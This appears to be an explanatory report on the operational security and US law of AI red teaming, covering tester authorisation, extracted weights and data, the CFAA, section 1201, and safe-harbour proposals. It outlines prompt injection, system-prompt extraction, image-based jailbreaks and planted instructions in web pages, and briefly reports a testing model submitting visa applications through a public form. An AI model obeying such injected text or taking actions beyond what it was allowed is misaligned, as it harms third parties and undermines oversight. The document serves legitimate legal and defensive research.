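# Operational security for AI red teams: extracted model weights and data, and the legal limits on testing live systems

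## What AI red teams obtain, and which rules bind them

An AI red team is a group of people, or of AI agents that people run, that attacks or probes an AI system to find its flaws. Testers also end up with material that descriptions of the work usually leave out, such as part of a model, a passage of its training data, a working password, or the records of customers who don't know about the test. Some tests run against production systems, which are live services with real customers and often belong to someone other than the tester. What the tester may do next depends on who gave permission and on several bodies of law, most of them older than AI testing.

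Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American Cold War simulations also used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. In computer security, a red team by definition has the owner's authorisation to imitate an attacker. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that AI researchers borrowed the term without this condition and now apply it to outsiders who test a released system with or without consent.

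Official usage is closer to the older sense. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the United States standards agency, describes "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer taking part. Most people in the field would also call a graduate student with a paid chatbot account and a list of prompts a red teamer, though the student fits that description poorly. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that a testing law that relied on such a loosely defined term would be open to many interpretations.

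### Testing the model and testing the computers around it

Testing a model's behaviour means sending it inputs to see whether it will give dangerous advice, repeat private data, or drop its safety rules under pressure. Penetration testing, the older practice, targets servers, accounts, networks, and outdated software.

Microsoft's red team tests both AI models and the software around them. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In one, a model that usually refused illegal requests in plain text often complied when the testers placed the same kind of instruction inside an image. That test needed only access to the model, and it yielded text. In another, the testers found an ordinary software bug in an AI product. An outdated component in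 a video-processing service could let an attacker reach the company's internal resources.

A third operation shows why the two kinds of testing are hard to separate. The testers used prompts to learn which internal functions an application had, got it to write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that anyone who gives a language model both private information and untrusted input must assume that the private information can leak. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore argues for combining the two practices and testing the whole deployed system.

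That is sound engineering advice, but it makes permission harder to write. Permission to question a chatbot does not obviously include permission to open the database behind it, and a single prompt can do both. Scope, the list of systems, methods and data that a permission covers, is therefore important. Testers also use sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a test away from outside systems, so that a mistake about scope harms nobody. A sandbox with a working internet connection gives much less of that protection.

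### Who the testers are

Authorisation is permission to access a computer or its data, given by someone entitled to give it. Some testers start with much more of it than others.

In-house red teamers start with the most access and permission, because their employer owns the system, asks for the attack and decides who sees the results. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, note that a company may keep testing in-house where intellectual property or legal considerations make using outsiders impractical. But an employer can authorize attacks only on its own systems. If the product runs on a rented cloud or calls another firm's service, the employee may also need that provider's consent.

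A contractor has the access that the client's contract grants. The contract typically names the systems, methods and dates, and sets terms on secrecy and on the return or destruction of data. Outside those terms, the contractor has no more right of access than any other outsider. If the client is wrong about which systems it owns, the contractor may break into someone else's system without the owner's permission.

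OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues list individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms among the candidates. The company chooses which version they see, from an early snapshot without safety measures to the product on sale, and tells them how to document what they find. Early access can give a tester with outside interests an unfair head start in research or business. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, extends a similar invitation to the public, but only for as long as the tester follows its stated rules.

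Uninvited outside testers use ordinary accounts and are bound by the terms of service. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Many of these testers do good-faith research, meaning that they test to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve safety or security. The United States Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge security research of this kind, but acting in good faith does not give a tester the owner's permission. Some companies and lawmakers address this with a safe harbour, a promise or a law that protects testers who keep to stated conditions.

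Official testers work for governments or on their behalf, and the source of their permission varies by place. In the European Union, it is statute. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page on the EU's AI Act, sets out the Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and request access. Providers that refuse face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies that access may extend to weights, source code and the hosting infrastructure, and to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. The experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain appropriate security protocols throughout their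 service, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

American officials depend on AI companies' consent to test their models. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements between its testing centre, CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such models are sensitive, and the public knows little about the terms on which officials hold them. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The centre, since renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to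 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

This kind of consent can also depend on a third party. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

An AI agent that carries out a test has at most the same permission as the people who run it, and it may not recognise the limits of that permission.

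### What testers end up holding

An artefact here is anything sensitive that a tester obtains. The most serious case is a complete set of weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has all of them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall a copied file, even if it closes that person's account.

Testers can sometimes obtain part of a model's weights, such as a single layer, through extraction, which means recovering weights or data by querying the model. Partial weights won't run as a model, but they can reveal design details that companies often keep from competitors, such as the model's internal dimensions, and they may help with further attacks. Laws against breaking into computers are hard to apply to extraction because testers don't have to enter a server.

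Memorised text is training data that a model reproduces word for word or nearly so. Some of it is harmless and widely available, some belongs to a publisher, and some contains names, addresses or medical details that the people concerned did not expect to resurface. Testers seldom know in advance which kind a model will produce.

Hidden reasoning is the text a model produces while working out an answer, which the developer withholds from users or shows only in summary. It may contain confidential instructions, or the contents of files the model has read, that the final answer leaves out. Competitors can also train their own models on it, so the developer has a commercial reason to protect it even when it contains no private data.

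Credentials are passwords, access keys and similar tokens. They are dangerous because of what they give access to. Even careful testers can exceed their permission, because the obvious way to prove that a leaked key works is to use it, and the original permission may not cover that further access.

Other people's records include customer files, private chats and internal company messages. With these records, the person at risk is usually someone other than the tester or the company under test.

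The tester's own log can hold all of these at once. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI instructs each red teamer to document findings, commonly as pairs of prompts and outputs, so a diligent tester collects the very material that should not spread. They also warn of information hazards. Leaking a technique for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous even if no secret data leaks with it.

### The layers of rules

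Contracts are the rules that bind testers most directly. Employees and contractors work under their own agreements, and everyone else must accept the terms of service to use the service. Those terms usually incorporate a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and the company can enforce them by closing the account or suing. A contract binds only its parties, so one between a tester and an AI company does not determine the rights of a customer whose data leaks.

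Hacking law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and Britain has the Computer Misuse Act. Courts have long disagreed over whether breaking a website's terms counts as hacking under the CFAA. Permission is the central issue under both laws, so a vague scope puts the tester at legal risk.

Copyright law covers the copying of protected works, including a long passage that a model has memorised and a tester saves. In the United States, it also restricts bypassing technical locks. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights are an obvious candidate. Under American federal law, reverse engineering is not improper in itself, but breaching a duty of secrecy is. Two people could therefore recover the same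 layer of a model by the same method and be in different legal positions because one of them had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Privacy law protects the people whom the data describes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable living person, and organisations that collect, store or share it need a legal ground for doing so, even if they obtained it by accident. American privacy law is split among more separate federal and state laws. The company under test cannot waive these rules on behalf of the people in its files. The practical answer for testers is data minimisation, which means taking and keeping only the data they need to prove the flaw.

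Disclosure mostly follows custom. Under coordinated disclosure, a tester tells the affected party first and publishes after an agreed or customary delay. Software security researchers have practised this for decades, but when Longpre and colleagues compared notes with others in AI testing, they found widely varying impressions of whether and when to notify a company before publication, and whether to release the prompts.

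Part of this custom is becoming a duty for the companies themselves. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios). Its statement did not specify a penalty for failing to disclose. The day before the task force's statement, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August.

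### One phone number, several layers

In May 2026 the reporter Matt Novak asked several chatbots for his own contact details. ChatGPT gave them, while Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to provide the phone number. Novak then asked ChatGPT for another number for Matt Novak in California, and it returned one belonging to a different man of that name in the Los Angeles area. He had set out to test only his own data but obtained a stranger's. This can also happen to users who aren't testing anything. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a case in which a user asked for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) reports that researchers at the university are studying how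 people can use chatbots to find personal information.

Suppose an uninvited tester gets a chatbot to reveal someone's phone number. If the terms of service forbid attempts to obtain private data, the company may close the tester's account. Hacking law probably matters little if the chatbot answered an ordinary question from a public web page, but much more if the tester tricked the system into opening a customer database. Copyright hardly matters for a single number, though it might for a whole page of a directory. Privacy law can apply as soon as the tester records the number, and each screenshot makes another copy to protect. Calling the number would confirm that the leak is real, but it would also disturb the person whose number was exposed.

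Testers customarily report the finding to the company, but custom is less clear about who should tell the stranger whose privacy is affected. An employee who ran the same test for the company would not breach the terms of service, but the privacy problem would be just as large.

Four questions bring out these differences, and they apply equally to a phone number and to a complete set of weights:

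1. Who gave permission, and did they have the right to give it?
2. What did the testers obtain?
3. What did they do with it?
4. Whom did they tell, and when?

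## United States hacking and copyright law applied to AI testing

Anyone who sends a prompt to a chatbot is using someone else's computer. Under the CFAA, the American hacking law, the legality of that use depends on whether the owner permitted it. The law dates from 1984, and its drafters had intruders in mind, not chatbots that take questions from the public in plain English and sometimes reveal material their owners meant to keep private.

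The provision that matters most to testers, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" certain kinds of information, including information from any "protected computer". Courts treat practically any machine on the internet as a protected computer, and reading information on a screen probably counts as obtaining it. An outsider with no permission at all acts "without authorization", while someone who is allowed to use the computer "exceeds authorized access" by taking information from it that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

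The same words support both a prosecution and a private lawsuit. A basic violation is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. It can become a felony with a maximum of five if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain. A company that sues usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000. There is no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. The word "intentionally" applies to the access, so a person who breaks in on purpose in order to help has still broken in on purpose. (Whose intention counts when an AI agent does the breaking in is a harder matter.)

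### Breaking the terms of service

For years, many courts read "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) broadly enough to cover anyone who used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), this made the CFAA a powerful basis for civil suits against people who had broken terms of service. Other courts required proof that the defendant had bypassed a technical barrier.

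In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely settled whether using permitted computer access for an improper purpose violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The request was part of an FBI sting, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA. In its brief, the Department of Justice (2020) argued that an officer given access solely for police work was not entitled to use it to get records for cash. Much of the dispute was about the word "so" in the statute's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it referred only to the means of obtaining the information, which was a computer the person had permission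 to use. Because Van Buren was allowed to use the database for work, his search for money did not violate the CFAA, even though it was improper.

The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person either may or may not enter a computer, or an area of it such as a file, folder or database, and the reason for entering is irrelevant. The justices observed that, under the government's reading, a person could commit a crime by reading the news on a work computer or embellishing a dating profile against the site's rules.

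An AI tester who has an ordinary account and ignores a clause against red teaming is in much the same position. The tester has breached a contract, but that does not by itself make the test a federal hacking offence. However, the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether contract terms can too. *Van Buren* seems to rule out hacking liability for breaking a clause against using a chatbot for security tests, because that clause limits use. But if a clause forbids customers ever to open the administrator's console, it limits access, and a court could still consider it in deciding whether access was authorized.

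In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this reasoning to public web pages. hiQ had used automated software to collect public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn had sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that a page open to everybody has no gate to raise or lower, so visiting it is probably not access "without authorization", even after such a letter. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and did not finally decide the point. The trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

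The case is of limited help to chatbot testers because much of what they want to test is behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an earlier case about password-protected accounts, the same appeals court held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can be. The suspended researchers whom Longpre and colleagues described should therefore be careful about opening a second account, particularly if the company has told them in writing to stay away.

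### The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy

Under the Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research, which the policy defines narrowly. The tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must take care to avoid harm. The results must primarily serve the security or safety of the class of devices or services tested, or of their users. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

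The same policy reads "exceeds authorized access" narrowly. It tells prosecutors to look for a computer divided into areas by code or configuration, and not merely by a contract or workplace rule. This may help AI testers more than the policy's definition of good faith does, because much AI testing has little to do with security flaws in the usual sense. The definition easily covers a prompt that opens a customer database, but it is a poor fit for a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy note that testers also look for discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic output, and that protections written for security research may not cover this work.

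The Justice Department's policy binds only its own prosecutors. The department can withdraw it without Congress's approval, and defendants cannot enforce it in court. A company can sue under the CFAA without anyone's approval, unless it has promised not to sue. State prosecutors enforce their own hacking laws, some of which, like California's, closely resemble the CFAA.

### Whether a safety filter is a gate

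Prompt injection means giving a model input that makes it ignore its earlier instructions or the limits its developer set. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar argue there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when the tester acts in good faith. They also point out that companies already use the language of hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a federal court in New York that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts, although the lawsuit was about copyright.

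They see little doubt that a tester who has no permission to use the model, and who gets around a login and extracts anything, has gained unauthorised access, and that good faith is no defence. The law is much less clear for a tester with an account, because it depends on what counts as an "area" of a language model. The box where a user types might be one area, and the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, might be another. Training data is even harder to place, because a model stores what it has memorised across its weights rather than in a separate location.

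*Van Buren* can be read either way on whether a tester who only types into the prompt box exceeds authorised access. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a part of the computer that is closed to them, which this tester has not done. Albert and colleagues compare the tester to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. But the Court also wrote of obtaining information located in areas that are off limits. Under that wording, the tester need not enter anything to exceed authorised access, and a judge might treat even a simple content filter as the limit.

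The narrow reading seems better for a system prompt. Each time a user sends a message, the software joins it to the system prompt and the model processes the two together, with no password or file permission separating them. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is more like a request for discretion than a lock. *Van Buren* also provides a legal reason for the narrow reading. If a sentence in a system prompt could act as a gate, a company could turn any of its terms of service into criminal law by pasting it there, which is the kind of result the majority was trying to avoid.

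A separate filter that blocks text before it reaches the user is a harder case, because it is code designed to withhold text. But it usually checks the content of the text rather than who is requesting it, so it does not function as a login.

The best argument for the broad reading is probably the comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form to retrieve or change data. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers such attacks illegal because they go against the software's intended function and the accepted ways of reaching information on a server. The comparison is persuasive where a chatbot can query a database of customer files. It is less persuasive where there is only a model, because a chatbot is meant to take instructions in ordinary language and nobody has listed which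 ones are permitted.

The CFAA also has provisions on damage, under which Albert and colleagues see less risk for a tester who only retrieves information. Courts generally take damage to mean harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system, which leaking a secret does not cause. Crashing the service or corrupting the answers that other customers receive could count as damage. In one case they discuss, *Pulte Homes*, an appeals court found that a union had plausibly caused damage without breaking into anything, because its campaign of calls and emails reduced a company's ability to use its own phones and inboxes. A tester on a production system therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep experiments away from other users.

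One damage provision in the statute requires both damage and loss. A leak that damages nothing should therefore fall outside it, although the rule against obtaining information could still apply. The paper overstates the risk by suggesting that an unauthorised tester who retrieves private data could be liable under the damage provision for the company's response costs alone, because it reads the provision as covering "damage" or "loss".

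Testers can also plant instructions in a web page or an email that someone else's AI assistant later reads. An innocent user's software then carries out the access, which the user did not intend. Albert and colleagues think liability is much less likely here if the attack only retrieves information, and Cornell Policy Review describes a gap in the law where the attack succeeds without anyone technically exceeding their access. A court might still find that the attacker used the innocent user as a tool. Albert and colleagues consider that theory for poisoned training data and call it novel.

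They also ask whether the First Amendment might protect a prompt written in plain English. The closest case they find is from 2008, when Boston's transit authority tried to stop MIT students from giving a conference talk about how to ride the subway free. It argued that the talk would transmit harmful information in breach of the CFAA. The judge doubted that reading, but the case settled without a written opinion. A tester would be unwise to rely heavily on this defence, because a prompt is meant to make a machine do something and courts give less protection to words that work like code.

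### One chatbot, three acts

Suppose a tester opens an ordinary account with an online shop whose chatbot can look up orders. The shop's terms forbid all testing.

The tester asks the chatbot for advice on running shoes, then uses role play to get it to insult a rival brand. This embarrasses the shop and breaches its terms, but it is very unlikely to be hacking. The tester used an open account for conversation, as the shop intended, and received only text that the model made up. The shop can close the account. It could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have trouble showing a loss.

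Next, the tester asks about an order number one digit away from their own, and the chatbot replies with a stranger's name and address. Whether this is hacking depends on which passage of *Van Buren* a judge prefers, because the tester used only the chat window but received information from another customer's file. If the shop's software normally checks who is asking and the prompt got around that check, the case that this was hacking is fairly strong. If the shop never built a check, the tester can argue that access was open, or in *Van Buren*'s terms, that the gate was up.

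Intention also matters. A tester may not have expected the first order number to return a stranger's record, but can't claim that after trying a thousand more. Federal prosecutors brought a case on similar facts against Andrew Auernheimer, after about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses were collected from an AT&T server by running through identification numbers. A jury convicted him in 2012. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, and it never decided whether the conduct was hacking. One stranger's record is enough to prove the flaw, so collecting a thousand would add considerable legal risk and very little evidence.

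Finally, the chatbot prints a password for the shop's administration system, and the tester logs in to see whether it works. This is the clearest violation, because the tester deliberately used someone else's password to enter a restricted system. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* cites guidance under which researchers stay within the CFAA if they use public resources or valid credentials "issued to you", and this password was not issued to the tester. A federal prosecutor might well decline the case if the tester looked at nothing and reported the password at once, but the shop could still sue if it had suffered enough loss. It is safer to report the password without trying it and let the shop test it.

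### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 nearly gave judges a chance to rule on prompt injection. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions, accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of trying to extract the chatbot's system prompt and called the attempts "cyberattacks". According to the complaint, Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie mixed ordinary questions about drugs with requests for the chatbot's instructions. OpenEvidence sued for hacking, theft of trade secrets, breach of contract, unfair competition and circumvention of a copyright lock. It also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get into the service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

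Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller incident. Pathway said that the case rested on a single 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot kept replying, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope. Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had used his real name but entered an invalid American provider number because Canadian doctors don't have one. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own engineering lead had posed as a physician to open an account with Pathway.

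On the hacking claim, Pathway relied on *hiQ* to argue that there was no gate because members of the public could use the chatbot without logging in. It also argued that it had obtained nothing. The first argument has some merit, but Pathway treated a preliminary ruling about web pages as a settled rule. It also said little about the provider number, which OpenEvidence used to decide who received unlimited access. If the tester had needed a false number to reach the information, the form would have looked a lot like a gate. Pathway also argued that the cost of blocking its accounts, which OpenEvidence put at $5,000 or more, was not the kind of technological harm that the CFAA covers.

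Pathway's other main argument was that a failed extraction cannot be a theft. The civil trade-secrets statute requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, and OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts and had not described the system prompt to the court, even under seal. However, the CFAA makes attempts a crime, so a tester whose extraction fails could still face prosecution. Pathway could also argue that a successful extraction through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, which JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* considers a potentially strong defence against a trade-secret claim.

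No judge ruled on OpenEvidence's claims against Pathway. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025 that alleged an elaborate conspiracy. That month the medical network Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, announced that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October, kept the right to bring the claims again, and said it would pursue them in the Doximity suit. It settled a third, similar case against Veracity Health soon afterwards. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) concludes that the Pathway suit left its key issues unanswered.

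Pathway was a commercial rival, so the case is an imperfect guide for safety researchers. The 2022 charging policy would hardly have covered a company studying a competitor's product for its own benefit. But OpenEvidence's legal theories did not depend on that rivalry, so another company could make the same hacking and contract claims against a university researcher who typed the same prompts.

### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

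OpenEvidence based its copyright claim on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. A person can break this rule without copying anything, and software counts as a copyrighted work, so the section has long worried people who take apart other companies' programs to look for flaws. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, may grant temporary exemptions for people whose lawful activities the ban obstructs. One current exemption covers good-faith security research.

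In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for a further exemption for "trustworthiness" research, to cover tests for problems such as bias as well as security flaws. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies on security research, supported the request, and the Justice Department wrote in favour of legal protection for such work. The Librarian refused the request, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

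The reason for the refusal is useful to testers. An exemption is available only where section 1201's ban on circumvention gets in the way, and the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that most of what the researchers described was not circumvention. Its *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation*, which the Librarian adopted in full, found that section 1201 does not inhibit research that gets around a model's safeguards through adversarial prompts or fine-tuning (further training). Pathway's lawyers later cited this part of the recommendation and summarised the office's reasoning to be that an adversarial prompt is technologically indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Geiger and Chopra add that the office also did not regard it as circumvention to open a new account after a ban or to get around limits on how fast a user may send requests.

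This helps a tester who receives a threatening letter, but it is weaker than an exemption. The office was explaining a recommendation, and a judge in a private lawsuit may find its view persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The view also doesn't cover other laws. In the office's view, a banned researcher who opens a new account has not circumvented a copyright lock. The researcher may still be breaking a contract and, after *Power Ventures*, risking liability under the CFAA.

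Conversely, the found password in the shop example, the riskiest of the three acts under hacking law, might not violate section 1201. Pathway cited a Massachusetts ruling that entering a valid username and password is not circumvention, even when the person has no right to use them.

Geiger and Chopra warn that the section probably still forbids breaking encryption or digital rights management for independent AI research done for purposes other than security. A researcher who decrypts a model file on a phone to measure racial bias may not have the exemption that might cover a colleague who decrypts the same file to look for a security hole. The Librarian's exemptions also do not cover distributing circumvention tools, which the statute bans separately.

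The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) records 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and petitions for new or wider ones that the office has grouped into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider in full. The exemption for security research therefore looks likely to remain in force until October 2030.

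A new exemption for AI trustworthiness research seems unlikely this time. Gayed's (2026) partial list of the ten classes, in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, includes captioning, smart televisions, video games and repair, but nothing on testing AI. The only remark about AI that Gayed cites from the office's notice is its confirmation that researchers at nonprofit institutions may break copyright locks to compile training data for AI models, within the limits of an exemption they already have. New petitions were due by 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed that date will probably have to wait for the round that ends in 2030.

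## Promises not to sue, and laws that protect good-faith testers

In March 2024 Longpre and 22 colleagues asked AI companies to promise publicly that they would not sue people who test their systems in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or close those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter with the same request, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

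### What the terms forbade in 2024

Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney restricted independent testing in their terms. To deter misuse, they prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. But it is hard to test those rules without attempting jailbreaks.

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check most of these cases. The exception is an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without giving a reason. Continuing his work cost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked credit cards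 and email addresses as well as accounts. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if someone knowingly infringes copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The authors also report that the terms led some researchers to choose milder tests, for instance on text instead of images, and some to share their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research. As the authors acknowledge, it leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely, so it may understate the problem.

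Several companies already had a safe harbour, but it covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so the promise gave much less protection to testers whose findings embarrassed them. Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported any harmful output immediately, though it gave no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the proposal, noted that it remained unclear which activities the extension covered.

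### What each side would promise

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that conflicted with the research. If somebody else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues describe a promise not to sue as protection from civil liability, not from prosecution. It could protect testers a little more than that, because the owner's written statement that the research was authorised gives a defendant a good answer to a hacking charge. The statement would not help if the output itself were illegal to create or possess.

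The technical safe harbour deals with retaliation through account closures, which a company can carry out in seconds without the expense and attention of a lawsuit. Under the proposal, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore access to anyone they had suspended wrongly. They would also promise not to restrict research merely because it was against their interests.

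In return, testers would keep to the systems in scope and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not intentionally access other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

The rule on data comes from ordinary security testing and suits AI research less well. A tester may need only one record to prove a flaw in a customer database, but a researcher measuring how often a model reproduces private details has to collect examples. The researcher can't support the result after deleting them all, a problem the proposal doesn't resolve.

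### Malicious users who claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that people caught misusing a model could not gain this protection just by claiming to be researchers. They take the argument from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media. Protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. A person who never reported the flaw, or who sold the data, would not qualify, so attackers would face the same legal risk as before.

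That answer works well for lawsuits, because a court has months to look at the evidence, but less well for account bans. When someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the company has to decide immediately whether to end the conversation, and a later finding of bad faith would not take back any instructions the chatbot had already given.

The authors accept that telling the two groups apart is the hard part of a technical safe harbour, and they suggest two ways to do it. In the first, universities and nonprofits would vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse under their access keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. In the second, researchers would register their plans in advance, listing their affiliation, topics, dates and the rules they expected to break. The company would check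 flagged accounts against the register and could suspend any that had no entry. Researchers suspended despite registering could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

Both would probably work for a university laboratory. The artist who tested Midjourney might have had trouble with either, since one criterion for an exemption is a link to a recognised research institution. The aim was to reduce favouritism in access, but a register could shift some of it from the AI companies to the universities.

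In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for these protections to Congress, which had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. A longer paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel and 32 others, 2025), offers legal wording for companies to adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also proposes a centre to pass reports on to every affected company, because researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that several share.

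### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations, including Anthropic. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that January as a standard text that any customer can adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, presented it as a way to fill the gap that the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy leaves for AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The text, *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, is about a page long and resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

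| Subject | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | Company treats the research as authorised | Company treats the research as authorised |
| Copyright locks | No claim under section 1201 | No legal action for bypassing technical protections |
| Terms of service | Waived for research under the policy | Waived "on a limited basis" |
| Reporting the tester | No promise | Company will not report the tester |
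| Account bans | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, plus an appeal | No promise |
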